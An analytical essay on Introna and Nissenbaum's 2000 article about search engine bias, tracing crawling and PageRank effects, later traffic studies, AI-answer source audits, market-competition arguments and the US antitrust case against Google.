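# Introna and Nissenbaum's "Shaping the Web: Why the Politics of Search Engines Matters" (2000)

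## What the article argued and the Web it described

*Shaping the Web: Why the Politics of Search Engines Matters* is an article by Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum, published in the journal *The Information Society* in 2000. They argued that search engine companies make political as well as technical choices when they decide which pages to include and which to rank highest. In their view, the choices made in the late 1990s favoured popular, wealthy and technically skilled sites. They thought this endangered the Web as a public good, by which they meant a shared space that serves everyone, and they doubted that competition would correct it.

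The Wilson Quarterly's short summary of the article for general readers, *Searching Web Equality*, describes Introna as a lecturer in information systems at the London School of Economics and Nissenbaum as a lecturer at Princeton University's Center for Human Values. Nissenbaum trained as a philosopher and later became known for a theory of privacy called contextual integrity.

The argument went through several versions. It began as a Princeton working paper, Introna and Nissenbaum's *Sustaining the Public Good Vision of the Internet* (1999). A version for computer professionals, Introna and Nissenbaum's *Defining the web* (2000), appeared in the January 2000 issue of the IEEE magazine *Computer*, and the *Information Society* article followed in the July–September issue. (Lancaster University's repository also lists the same journal pages under another title, *The internet as a democratic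 medium* (2000), which is not a separate article.) Routledge later reprinted the article in a collection on computer ethics as Introna and Nissenbaum's *Shaping the web* (2007). The working paper's abstract complains that search engines exclude "certain sites", and the reprint's abstract adds "certain types of sites". The addition matters because any selection leaves some sites out, and the complaint becomes political when the same types are repeatedly excluded.

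### Search in 1999

Most search engines of the period relied on a crawler, or spider, a program that follows links from page to page and collects what it finds. The search company keeps a record of the collected pages, called the index. Software then finds the entries that match a user's query and ranks them. A page outside the index cannot appear in the results, however well it answers the query. A page far down the ranking was little more likely to be seen, since most engines showed ten results on the first screen.

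No single company dominated Web search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* dates Excite to 1993, Lycos and Infoseek to 1994, AltaVista and LookSmart to 1995, and Ask Jeeves to 1997. Yahoo! was mainly a directory. Its editors reviewed the sites people submitted and listed the ones they accepted under subject headings, so inclusion depended on an editor's judgement rather than on whether a crawler reached the site.

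Google had only recently become a business. By its own corporate history, the company opened its first office in a garage in Menlo Park, California, in September 1998 and had eight employees the following February. It announced $25 million in venture capital in June 1999 and took the "beta" label off its site that September. Its distinguishing idea was to judge a page partly by its backlinks, the links to it from other pages. The founders had first tried to license their technology to the big portals, the sites where many people started when they went on the Web, but by the company's account the head of one portal told them, "Our users don't really care about search."

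Introna and Nissenbaum thought that a dozen competing search engines could all be biased in the same direction. Their complaint was not about a monopoly, though some readers may think of search as one company's domain.

Introna and Nissenbaum took their figures on how much of the Web these rivals reached from "Accessibility of Information on the Web," by Steve Lawrence and C. Lee Giles of the NEC Research Institute, published in *Nature* in July 1999. Lawrence and Giles first tested random Internet addresses for Web servers. According to a digest of the press coverage, *ART:Lawrence (NYT), Web Size*, they estimated that there were 16 million servers, of which roughly 2.8 million were open to the public and held pages that an engine could index. They then multiplied the number of public servers by the average number of pages on a sample of 2,500 of them, a little under 300, to estimate that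 the Web had about 800 million pages as of February 1999. To measure coverage, they ran 1,050 queries on 11 engines.

Northern Light had the largest index, with 128 million pages, or 16% of the total. Schofield (1999), in *Searching for the perfect engine*, reported other engines' shares to newspaper readers: 15.5% for AltaVista, 11.3% for HotBot, 7.4% for Yahoo!, 5.6% for Excite and "a feeble 2,5%" for Lycos. Google covered 7.8%. All 11 engines together covered about 42%. In an earlier study, when they estimated the Web at 320 million pages, the same researchers had put combined coverage at about 60%, and they concluded that the engines were falling behind the Web's growth.

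Low coverage alone does not amount to bias, since an index holding a random sixth of the Web would miss most pages without favouring any kind of site. Introna and Nissenbaum needed evidence that search engines favoured some sites over others, and Lawrence and Giles supplied some. They found that engines were more likely to index a site if it had many links pointing to it, if it was American rather than foreign, and if it was commercial rather than educational.

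The percentages soon spread through the press, and Michael Dahn, who managed library services at a Florida law firm, wrote *Counting Angels on a Pinhead* (2000) to ask people to stop quoting them. He pointed out that the figure of 800 million covered only the "publicly indexable" Web. It left out pages behind search forms or passwords, pages whose owners had told crawlers to stay away, and most documents in formats such as PDF, many of which anyone could read for free. Lawrence and Giles also had not subtracted dead links. About 9.8% of Northern Light's index pointed to pages that no longer existed, which lowers its share from 16% to 14.4%.

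These corrections all lower the coverage figures, so they don't weaken Introna and Nissenbaum's case. Dahn's point that the indexes were growing fast is more of a challenge to it. By July 1999 Northern Light had passed 150 million pages and a newcomer, Fast Search, had about 200 million. In June 2000, just before the journal article came out, Google announced an index of a billion pages. The Web had grown too, and if it kept up the pace between Lawrence and Giles's two estimates, it would have held about 2.3 billion indexable pages by then. Google's index would have covered a little under half of them. This rough extrapolation suggests that the 16% ceiling was out of date by the time the article appeared in print, but that the broader worry about pages no one could find through a search engine still applied.

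Dahn also mentions that Excite's director of search products had said the company deliberately ignored a large part of the Web for the sake of its customers, not because of any technical limit. This remark may matter more here than any of the numbers, because it means that at least some of the gaps came from a company's view of what people wanted.

### What "political" means

Introna and Nissenbaum called such decisions political in the wider sense used in the study of technology, not to accuse anyone of partisanship. The usual reference for this sense is Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", published in Daedalus' *Modern Technology* (1980). Winner took politics to mean "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", along with the activities within them. On this view, the design of a machine can determine who gets what in a community, much as a law can, even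 if no one intends the result.

Winner's example is the tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onwards. The machine cut harvesting costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, and only large growers could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from around 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The researchers set out to solve an agricultural problem, and their solution redistributed a good deal of money and power, though as far as Winner knew, nobody had ever claimed that this was a plot.

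A ranking rule written with the average user in mind may push small sites off the first screen even if the engineer who wrote it has nothing against them. Introna and Nissenbaum wrote that exclusion happens "in some cases by design and in some, accidentally". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them on this point to dispute the assumption that search technology is value-neutral.

Two other ideas in Winner's essay help explain why the argument was worth making in 2000. First, he distinguished technologies that people could have arranged differently from a smaller class, most clearly the atom bomb, that require a particular form of authority whatever people prefer. Search engines, like the harvester, belong to the first group, so it makes sense to ask for different rules. Second, Winner thought that people have the most choice when a technology is new, and less as they invest in the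 first design and get used to it. Web search was less than a decade old in 2000.

Nissenbaum had already developed a more exact vocabulary for bias with Batya Friedman in "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996). They called a system biased when it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others, and they traced such bias to three sources. Preexisting bias comes from society or the designer's own attitudes, technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or method, and emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designer assumed.

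One of Introna and Nissenbaum's cases, airline reservation systems, closely parallels their argument about search. Travel agents in the United States booked flights through computer systems that the big American airlines owned. The software gave preference to journeys on which one airline flew every leg. Foreign airlines had few or no routes inside the country, so their flights tended to appear on later screens, which busy agents seldom reached. Although the systems included every flight, the order in which they listed them hurt the foreign airlines.

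Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, bias must be both systematic and unfair, and unfairness is the harder condition to establish for a search engine. Every ranking systematically puts some kinds of page ahead of others. Regularly placing pages about Fiji above pages about Finland for the query "Fiji" is not unfair. In the 2000 article, search engine bias covers any systematic favouring of some kinds of site over others, intended or not. To show that such favouring is also unfair, Introna and Nissenbaum had to explain what the Web is for and what its users can reasonably expect of it.

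### The Web as a public good

Introna and Nissenbaum's explanation starts from the idea of access, which they understood more broadly than most people did in the 1990s. Most discussion then was about who could get online at all, which depended on computers, connections and fees. Introna and Nissenbaum distinguished seekers, who are looking for something, from those who wish to be found, who have put up a site and want others to see it. In their view, full access has to serve both groups. Someone whose page is not listed by any search engine is free to publish but has almost no audience.

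Introna and Nissenbaum give the example of someone looking for a holiday rental in Fiji, who enters a query, looks over the first few results and books a suitable place. The traveller is satisfied, but other owners in Fiji may have equally good places whose pages the engine ranked far down the list or never indexed. Those owners have lost a chance at a customer, and the traveller has no way of knowing that they exist. Users' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an engine treats sites fairly, which bears on whether competition for users could correct the bias.

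The example proves less than it may seem to. A first screen with ten places cannot list fifty rentals, so some owners will be left off however the engine ranks them. They have a grievance only if the omissions follow a pattern, such as a large hotel chain always appearing on the first screen and a family with two rooms never appearing there. Even then, somebody might answer that this is normal in business and that the family should buy an advertisement.

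Introna and Nissenbaum replied that the Web is more than a place of business. They saw it as a public space comparable to parks, museums and schools, a forum for political discussion, and a source of information that citizens need. They called it a public good because it served these purposes. Economists use the term differently, for a good that one person can use without leaving less for others and from which it is hard to exclude anyone, such as street lighting. In their abstract, they wrote that biased search would narrow the Web's role in society, contrary to the ideals that had won it wide support.

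To explain why a good of this kind should not simply go to the highest bidder, Introna and Nissenbaum drew on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). Anderson argued that different goods call for different rules of distribution. Under market norms, people get what they want and can pay for without having to justify wanting it, and they take their money elsewhere if they are unhappy. These norms suit goods such as shoes. For other goods, including schools and public places, Anderson held that distribution should follow public principles that citizens can debate and that do not exclude people who cannot pay. Renting out park benches by the hour, for example, would somewhat change the character of the park.

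Search engines are less like parks than the comparison suggests. A city usually owns its park. The Internet grew out of publicly funded networks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, but private investors paid for the engines, and private people and firms owned many of the pages. Someone could accept that the Web is a public space and still think a search company is more like the publisher of a guidebook, free to recommend whatever it likes. Introna and Nissenbaum answered that, for seekers, the Web consists of what they can find. If that is right, the guidebook comparison understates the power of search engines. A visitor can walk around a city without a guidebook, but a page that no engine lists is nearly unreachable for anyone who doesn't already have its address or a link to it.

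Introna and Nissenbaum admitted that their argument would not persuade a reader who rejected their vision of the Web. Someone who regards the Web purely as a marketplace can accept every finding about the engines' coverage and bias and still see nothing to correct. Their claims about which sites the engines favoured do not depend on that vision, and readers can check them against how the engines worked.

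## How crawling, indexing and ranking favour some sites

Suppose that in 1999 someone put up a page about repairing old harmoniums on GeoCities, a free home page host. For a stranger to find it through a search engine, the engine had to index the page and then rank it above other pages that matched the query. Introna and Nissenbaum examined the stages at which a page like this could be left out or ranked too low to be found, and argued that small and unskilled publishers were at a disadvantage at nearly all of them.

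### Getting into the index

At Yahoo! the page stayed out of the directory if an editor turned it down or never got round to the submission.

At most other engines, a crawler made the first selection. It put the links it found into a queue, so a page with no backlinks never entered it unless the page's owner submitted the address. The queue grew faster than the crawler could work through it, so the order the company chose strongly affected which pages the crawler reached.

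Companies kept these rules secret, so Introna and Nissenbaum turned to published research. In *Efficient crawling through URL ordering* (1998), Cho, Garcia-Molina and Page asked which pages a crawler should fetch first when it cannot fetch them all. (Page is Larry Page, who founded Google with Sergey Brin that same year.) They proposed starting with "important" pages, and Introna and Nissenbaum took up three of their measures of importance. The simplest is a count of a page's backlinks. PageRank also counts backlinks, but gives more weight to those from pages that themselves score highly. Location depends only on the page's address, so a crawler might prefer addresses that end in ".com" or contain few slashes. GeoCities sorted its home pages into themed neighbourhoods, which put several slashes into each address, so a crawler that preferred fewer slashes would give the harmonium page low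 priority whatever it contained.

Cho and colleagues tested their ideas on 179,000 pages at Stanford. According to *Breadth-first search crawling yields high-quality pages*, a later paper on the same problem, they compared crawls that took pages by backlinks, by PageRank, in order of discovery and at random. They reported that a good ordering reached important pages significantly faster. This is partly a matter of definition, since a page with many backlinks counted as important. The experiment also covered only one university, and it shows what a search company could do rather than what AltaVista or Excite did.

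Well-linked pages probably had an advantage even at companies with no such rule. A crawler that takes pages in the order it finds them is likely to reach a page with a thousand backlinks early, because any of those links can lead it there.

Engines also indexed only part of some large hosts. In Introna and Nissenbaum's example, AltaVista held 51,570 of about 300,000 pages on GeoCities, or roughly 17%. Lawrence and Giles put AltaVista's coverage of the whole Web at 15.5%, so the GeoCities figure alone doesn't show that AltaVista treated GeoCities worse than other hosts. But partial indexing doesn't affect everyone equally. If an engine takes a limited number of pages from each host, a company with its own 50-page site may have every page indexed, while the harmonium enthusiast competes for a place with everybody else on GeoCities.

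### How links become a score

PageRank matters for both crawling and ranking, so it is worth seeing how it works. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, write the score of a page p as

PR(p) = d + (1 − d) × the sum of PR(q)/c(q) over all pages q that link to p

where c(q) is the number of links on page q. Each page's score is thus split equally among the pages it links to. The formula describes an imaginary user who clicks on links at random and who, with probability d, jumps to a random page instead. The more often this user would land on a page, the higher its score. Since every score depends on other scores, the program starts with all of them at 1 and recalculates until they settle.

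With d = 0.3, the value Cho and Roy used, a page whose only backlink comes from a page with a score of 10 and five outgoing links gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 10/5 = 1.7. A page with five backlinks, from pages that each score 1 and have five outgoing links, gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 5 × 1/5 = 1.0. The second page would need ten such links to match the first. One link from a well-known site can therefore raise a page's score more than links from several enthusiasts' sites.

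Ranking by backlinks also favours pages in large fields. Suppose there are 10,000 sites about personal finance and 40 about harmoniums. A mediocre finance page, linked to by only one in 200 of the others, has about 50 backlinks. The best harmonium page, linked to by every other site in its field, has 39. If all the linking pages score 1 and have ten outgoing links, the finance page scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 50/10 = 3.8 and the harmonium page scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 39/10 = 3.03. A crawler with room for one more page would take the finance page, even though every other harmonium site recommends the harmonium page.

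Once both pages are indexed, however, they rarely compete, because few queries match both. The size of a field therefore puts pages at a disadvantage mainly in crawling, and much less in ranking.

### Ranking and payment

Search engines in 1999 ranked pages largely by their words. A page ranked higher if the words of the query appeared in its title, near the top or many times. This favoured owners who knew the rules or could hire someone who did. An excellent page on harmonium repair titled "Grandfather's old friend" might rank very low in a search for "harmonium repair". Some engines, especially Google, also ranked pages by links, so a page with few backlinks, already less likely to be crawled and indexed, could also rank lower.

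Site owners could also pay for prominence. GoTo.com, an engine that opened in 1998, sold places in its results to the highest bidder, and in April 1999 AltaVista said it would let advertisers pay for top positions. Advertisers could also buy a keyword, so that their banner appeared whenever somebody searched for that word. These banners didn't change the ranking, but they occupied the part of the screen that people see first. Paid placement is the simplest of Introna and Nissenbaum's cases, since readers can see that it favours owners with money without knowing how links affect ranking.

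### Do popular pages become more popular?

If links help people find a page, and people link to what they find, then pages that already have many links should collect most of the new ones. Cho and Roy tested this by crawling 154 sites twice, seven months apart. They collected between 4.6 and 5 million pages each time and used the links on them to count backlinks for the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both datasets. The 20% of pages with the most backlinks in the first crawl gained about 8 million links, more than 70% of all the new ones, while the 60% with the fewest gained almost none.

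This fits the prediction, but the crawls alone cannot show that search engines were responsible. Well-linked pages are also easier to find by following links, so they would probably have pulled ahead even without search engines. Some of them presumably had many links because they were good. Cho and Roy acknowledged that they had no Web without search engines for comparison. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) pointed out that even the owner of the most popular engine could not run a clean experiment, because its earlier rankings would already have changed which pages people visited and linked to.

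The pages just below the top 20% gained links faster than the top pages did, relative to the number they already had, so the top pages were not pulling away from everyone. The comparison also covers only pages present in both crawls, so it leaves out any that appeared in between, the kind of new page Cho and Roy were most worried about.

Cho and Roy therefore built a model in which a page's popularity is the share of users who like it, and its quality is the chance that a visitor will like it. If people only surf from link to link, visits are proportional to popularity. If everyone uses one search engine, visits depend on rank. Cho and Roy inferred from AltaVista's query logs that clicks are inversely proportional to rank to the power of 3/2. A crawl of about 100 million pages suggested that rank is inversely proportional to PageRank to the same power. Multiplying the two exponents makes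 visits proportional to popularity to the power of 9/4. A page that 90% of users like then gets 140 times as many visits as a page that 10% like, compared with nine times as many if people only surf.

Cho and Roy modelled an excellent new page that one user in 100 million likes at the start. The page becomes popular in under 25 units of time if users find pages by surfing, but takes 1,650 if they find them by searching, 66 times as long (their introduction rounds this to 60). With searching, its popularity eventually rises very quickly, because a good rank brings many visitors.

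The size of the delay depends on strong assumptions. The model has one search engine, which returns the same list in the same order to everybody, and nobody discovers pages in any other way. Cho and Roy defended this as a rough description of what happens with a single query, such as "XML", for which the same pages compete each time.

A small experiment by Pandey and colleagues supports the idea for a single list. They set up a site of several thousand pages, each with a joke or quotation, and randomly divided 962 volunteers into two groups. One group saw the pages ranked strictly by popularity. In the other, new pages entered just below position 20, where they had some chance of attracting readers. Over 45 days, the share of votes that rated an item funny was about 60% larger in the second group. Popularity ranking had evidently been hiding good jokes, which was bad for readers as well as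 for the pages.

### Why varied queries help smaller sites

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, tested the prediction against traffic. They mention Introna and Nissenbaum among the writers who had raised its social and political implications. For 28,164 sites, they got backlink counts from Yahoo! and three months of page views from Alexa, whose browser toolbar recorded what its users looked at.

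If people only surfed, a site with ten times as many backlinks should get about ten times the traffic. If they only searched, and a model like Cho and Roy's were right, it should get between 63 and 178 times as much, depending on the exponents. Over much of the range, the actual figure was about six. Popular sites still got more visits, but their advantage was smaller than surfing alone would produce.

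Fortunato and colleagues explained this by the variety of things people search for. Cho and Roy's model ranks every page against every other page, but a real query brings up only the pages that match it. The harmonium page may be millionth on the Web by PageRank and still come first among the thirty pages that match "harmonium repair". Clicks are also less unequal when the list is short. At the click rates Fortunato's team found in AltaVista's logs, the first result gets roughly 1,600 times as many clicks as the hundredth, but only 40 times as many as the tenth.

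To test whether this was enough to explain the traffic, they simulated 4.5 million queries on a network of a million pages. The result lists varied in length as they did for 200,000 real AltaVista queries, which matched anywhere from a handful of pages to tens of millions. The simulated traffic closely matched the measured traffic.

Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006) gave an earlier version of their paper a bolder title, *The egalitarian effect of search engines*. The journal version uses the word "mitigation", which seems more accurate. Alexa's users may not have been typical, and their page views include visits through links, bookmarks and email as well as search, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of search any more than the crawls did. The simulation also assumes that a page's PageRank doesn't affect whether it matches a query. More important for Introna and Nissenbaum's argument,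 all but 2,040 of the sites came from Yahoo!'s random page service. Yahoo! already knew about those sites, so the sample provides little evidence about sites that never got into an index.

Cho and Roy's result can be reconciled with this one. Within a topic, where the same pages compete for the same query, popularity can keep a new page ranked low for a long time. Across topics, specific queries give small fields an audience they would not get from surfing. The harmonium page is therefore fairly easy to find once an engine has indexed it, but the family with two rooms to let in Fiji risks being ranked too low to be found, because every big hotel on the islands competes for the same query.

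### Sources in AI-written answers

In a generative search engine, a language model writes an answer and cites some of the pages it drew on. Google's version, AI Overviews, appears above the ordinary results. Several recent audits have compared the cited pages with ordinary search results, and their findings can be used to test again whether search favours popular sites.

For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 through Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Google produced an AI Overview for 51.5% of the queries in the subset that best represents real users. All three systems gave sources for 7,439 queries, but their source lists had little in common. On average, only 18% of the pages that either ordinary search or AI Overviews returned for a query appeared in both lists.

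The AI systems relied less on popular sites than ordinary search did. Of the sources in first place, 52.7% came from the Web's 1,000 most popular domains in ordinary search, compared with 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. AI Overviews differed from ordinary search mainly in which sites came first, since the shares across all sources were nearly equal, at 36.5% and 37.8%.

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, got a similar result with 4,706 queries and five systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. On average, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews drew on were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% from the top 100. The 53% figure varies with the queries. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery audited 55,393 queries and found that nearly 30% of the cited domains were absent from the first page, according to *User First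 Intelligence* (2026). Even at the lower figure, a page that misses the first screen of results can now reach readers through AI answers.

Some large sites did gain. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited google.com and YouTube, which Google owns, significantly more often than ordinary search did, and that both AI systems cited government and educational institutions less. Because the study is descriptive, we can't tell from it whether Google is favouring its own sites or videos happen to suit these answers. Individuals also make much of what is on YouTube, though people who watch it there are still on a Google site. Either way, this is a systematic preference for one company's sites, which makes it a bias in Introna and Nissenbaum's sense.

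Citations can also be concentrated in a few domains even when many little-known sites bring down the average popularity of the sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 7,675 domains, of which 25 received 23.8% of all citations and 59.1% received only one citation each. The Gini index, which is 0 when every domain gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single domain gets them all, was 0.68. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not measure ordinary search results in the same way, so their figures don't show that generative search is more concentrated than ordinary search.

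Concentration differs widely between companies. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports a Gini index of 0.895 for the AI answers of Baidu, the Chinese search engine, against 0.500 for Google's answers in Chinese and 0.462 for its answers in English. The top domain accounted for 27.1% of Baidu's sources, compared with 6.6% of Google's in Chinese and 5.5% in English. Language alone therefore can't explain the difference, and AI search does not have to be as concentrated as Baidu's.

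Some of the visibility that popular sites have lost to lesser-known ones has gone to AI-generated pages rather than to the small publishers Introna and Nissenbaum had in mind. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through a detector and found that about 16% were probably AI-generated. Only 2.9% of those pages came from the 25 most-cited domains. The true share of AI-generated pages may be higher, because the detector had missed nearly a third of the articles in a test sample from sites known for AI-generated content.

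Publishers can also lose visibility by their own choice. Google lets sites opt out of having their content used to train Gemini and as a source for its answers. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers that had opted out, including the BBC and Reuters. AI Overviews also cited such sites less, although the opt-out does not apply to AI Overviews.

A page can lose readers even when no other page takes its place. Kirsten and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that decides whether to search. For a typical query, it cited no pages and answered from what it had learned in training. Someone who asks such a system how to mend a harmonium may get good advice without learning that the enthusiast's page exists.

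## Whether competition corrects the bias, and what the authors proposed instead

The usual objection to Introna and Nissenbaum is that competition will correct the bias. If an engine keeps leaving out pages that people want, its users will switch to another, which is free and takes a few seconds. Engines make their money from advertisers, who pay for an audience, so an engine that lost its users would have to improve its results or close.

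Something like this happened over the next few years, as people left AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos for Google because its results were better. Vaheesan (2026) grants in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google captured the market by making a superior tool, even though Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, has filed court briefs against the company.

### Why Introna and Nissenbaum doubted the market

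Introna and Nissenbaum replied that a market works this way only if people know what they are choosing between, and the satisfied traveller in their Fiji example did not. Most seekers also didn't know how engines selected pages. Someone who thinks an engine finds whatever is out there will blame poor results on the Web and won't think of trying another engine.

Site owners compete with very unequal means, since a hotel chain can pay for prominence and a family with two rooms to let probably can't. Nor can the family put pressure on the search company by leaving, because the family was never a paying customer.

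Introna and Nissenbaum also thought that engines lose little by neglecting small interests. An engine might serve 80% of seekers well, neglect the other 20% and still do excellent business. These percentages are illustrative. More recent data suggest that neglect would lose an engine more business than this. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, examined a year of searches on Microsoft's Bing and found that 38.7% were for queries that people had entered fewer than 100 times. An engine that handled rare queries badly would fail on more than a third of its searches. But a rare query isn't always a rare interest, since people word the same question in many ways. An engine can also often satisfy a seeker with a page from a large site when one from a small site would have done as well.

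Introna and Nissenbaum followed Anderson in holding that some goods should not go to whoever can pay, so even a market without any of these defects would not have settled the matter for them.

### Granka's defence of the market

Ten years later, Granka (2010) replied in the same journal with *The Politics of Search*, arguing that competition and consumer choice had worked better than Introna and Nissenbaum predicted. Granka was in Stanford's communication department and also worked in user research at Google, so the article is partly an insider's defence of the industry. However, it rests on published experiments that readers can judge for themselves.

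In the most relevant experiments, researchers secretly reversed the order of the ten results on a search page. On average, people spent longer looking at the page, clicked on more results, chose results further down and were more likely to rephrase the query. Eye-tracking studies found that people usually looked at three or four results, but at more when the decision would cost them money, as in planning a trip. The Fiji traveller may therefore be choosier than Introna and Nissenbaum supposed. Granka concluded that people notice quality and that the best engines will attract the most visitors. She saw no need for regulation as long as engines are run ethically.

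These experiments show that people can recognize a bad ordering of pages they can see. In the reversed lists, the good results were still on the screen. Introna and Nissenbaum were mainly worried about pages on the fourth screen or outside the index, which users can't discover by reading the visible results more carefully.

People also correct only partly for a bad order, so the order in which an engine lists pages still moves a good deal of traffic. Allcott and colleagues repeated the reversal outside the laboratory, using a browser extension that reversed Bing's results for some of the people who had agreed to try it. The results people clicked on had an average original rank of 1.6 when shown in the normal order and 5.1 when shown in reverse. On a page of ten results, the reversed average would have been around 9.4 for someone who always clicked in the same places, and still 1.6 for someone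 who ignored position altogether. By this rough reckoning, people made up for a little more than half of the damage. In the experiment in *An engine not a camera* (2024), swapping Google's first result with the second or third also significantly changed where people clicked.

Granka also cited a survey in which more than 60% of searchers said they used more than one engine. That figure dates from 2008, and people who use several engines may still do most of their searching on one. Before Allcott's experiment began, 96% of participants did most of their searching on Google. Granka admitted that new engines struggled to enter the market, because they need a great many computers before they can answer their first query.

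Granka's most useful suggestion was to take a sample of queries and ask, for each, who owns the top 10 or 20 sites and how much new information each result adds to those before it. Critics had mostly looked at total traffic, found that a few sites took most of it, and blamed search engines. Granka answered that total traffic mainly reflects mass taste. A search for "obama" and one for "obama health care plan" are separate markets, and a little-known site may do well in the second even if large sites fill the results for the first. More sources are not automatically better for the reader, since a large hospital's page on diabetes may well be more reliable than one doctor's blog.

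Fortunato and colleagues' traffic study supports Granka on the first point, since it found that varied queries help smaller sites. But counting owners query by query could also strengthen Introna and Nissenbaum's case. If three hotel groups owned all of the first 20 results for "holiday rental Fiji", this count would show it, whereas a measure of total traffic would not. Granka set aside the interests of site owners as outside her scope, but Introna and Nissenbaum were concerned about owners as well as seekers. The owner of a guesthouse left out of the results loses bookings even if seekers would gain nothing from seeing one more option.

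### Why people stay with Google

If the market defence is right, people who are unhappy with an engine will leave it. Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment to find out why so few people leave Google, which handles about 90% of the world's Web searches. They recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States, randomly assigned them to groups and recorded their searches for about two months.

One group simply had to choose a default search engine, and got step-by-step help setting it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Bing, so inconvenience was evidently not keeping the rest at Google.

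The researchers offered another group money, $10 in most cases, to use Bing for two weeks. For $10, 58% of Google users switched. After the two weeks, these people had to choose again without payment, and 33% stayed with Bing. When asked why, 57% of those who stayed said they had got used to Bing, and 66% said it was better than they had expected, although they could have tried it for free at any time in the previous decade.

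Allcott and colleagues offered a third group $10 to change their default to Bing for only two days, and didn't remind them to change it back. Of those who accepted, 46% were still on Bing two months later. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. The researchers estimate that about a third of users never pay attention to which search engine they have.

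The reversed rankings provide the most direct test of whether bad results drive people away. People who saw them rated Bing's quality clearly lower than others who tried it, so they had noticed the problem. Yet the reversal reduced Bing's later share among them by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance (the data are compatible with a drop of up to 9 points). Google's experiments, disclosed in court, also suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. If people seldom leave over a fault they can see, they are even less likely to leave because the results omit a page they have never heard of.

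Most people do seem to prefer Google, some of them strongly. In Allcott and colleagues' model, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%, leaving Google with about three-quarters of the desktop market. Their sample was younger and better educated than the public, and the experiment didn't cover phones, where changing the default may be harder. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes a similar experiment on iPhones, which has yet to produce results. Three of the five on Allcott's team used to work at Microsoft Research, one has consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data.

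### The case against Google

The United States Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and on 5 August 2024 a federal court in Washington held that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The case was largely about the roughly $26 billion a year Google was paying to be the default search engine on other companies' browsers and phones. The experiment helps explain why being the default was worth so much, since people who start with Google rarely find out what other search engines are like.

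The court set out remedies in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), filed on 2 September. As Kandula and colleagues summarize it, Google may keep paying for default positions, but only in contracts of up to a year, and it must share certain search data with "qualified competitors". The reasoning for sharing data is that small engines can't improve without seeing what large numbers of people search for and click on.

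Allcott and colleagues' estimates suggest that this will not change much. They calculate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they call this part of their work speculative. Making Bing the default everywhere would move many more people to it, but would cost users the equivalent of $73 per person a year, because many would be stuck with an engine they like less. Their most promising option is to make Bing the default for a while and then ask people to choose. In their model, Google's share falls by 15 points and users are on balance no worse off.

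Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case want to ban Google from paying to be the default on phones. Without a ban, they argue, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues in a brief covered in October by MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For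 Search Appeal*, so in early December 2026 both the verdict and the remedies could still be reversed.

The 2024 verdict weakens the market defence, which depends on rivals having a fair chance of winning users. The verdict doesn't establish that Google's ranking treats small sites unfairly, because the court wasn't asked to decide that. Even a complete victory for the government might not help the family in Fiji. If Bing's share doubled but Bing also put the big hotels first, the family would be just as hard to find.

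### Disclosure, public support and fairer design

Introna and Nissenbaum didn't expect the market to correct the bias, so they proposed three remedies. As a first step, they wanted search companies to disclose fully and truthfully their rules for indexing and ranking pages, in terms most users could understand. People searching could then choose an engine knowing what it tends to leave out, and site owners would know what determined whether their pages were listed and how high they ranked.

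The standard objection is that disclosure helps spammers, people who manipulate rankings to push up worthless pages. Introna and Nissenbaum conceded that it might, but replied that spam would do much less harm if seekers and site owners knew each engine's biases. This reply is the weakest part of their proposal. Knowing that an engine gives weight to page titles doesn't help a seeker tell a genuine title from a rigged one, and a spammer has far more reason to study the rules than someone looking for a holiday rental.

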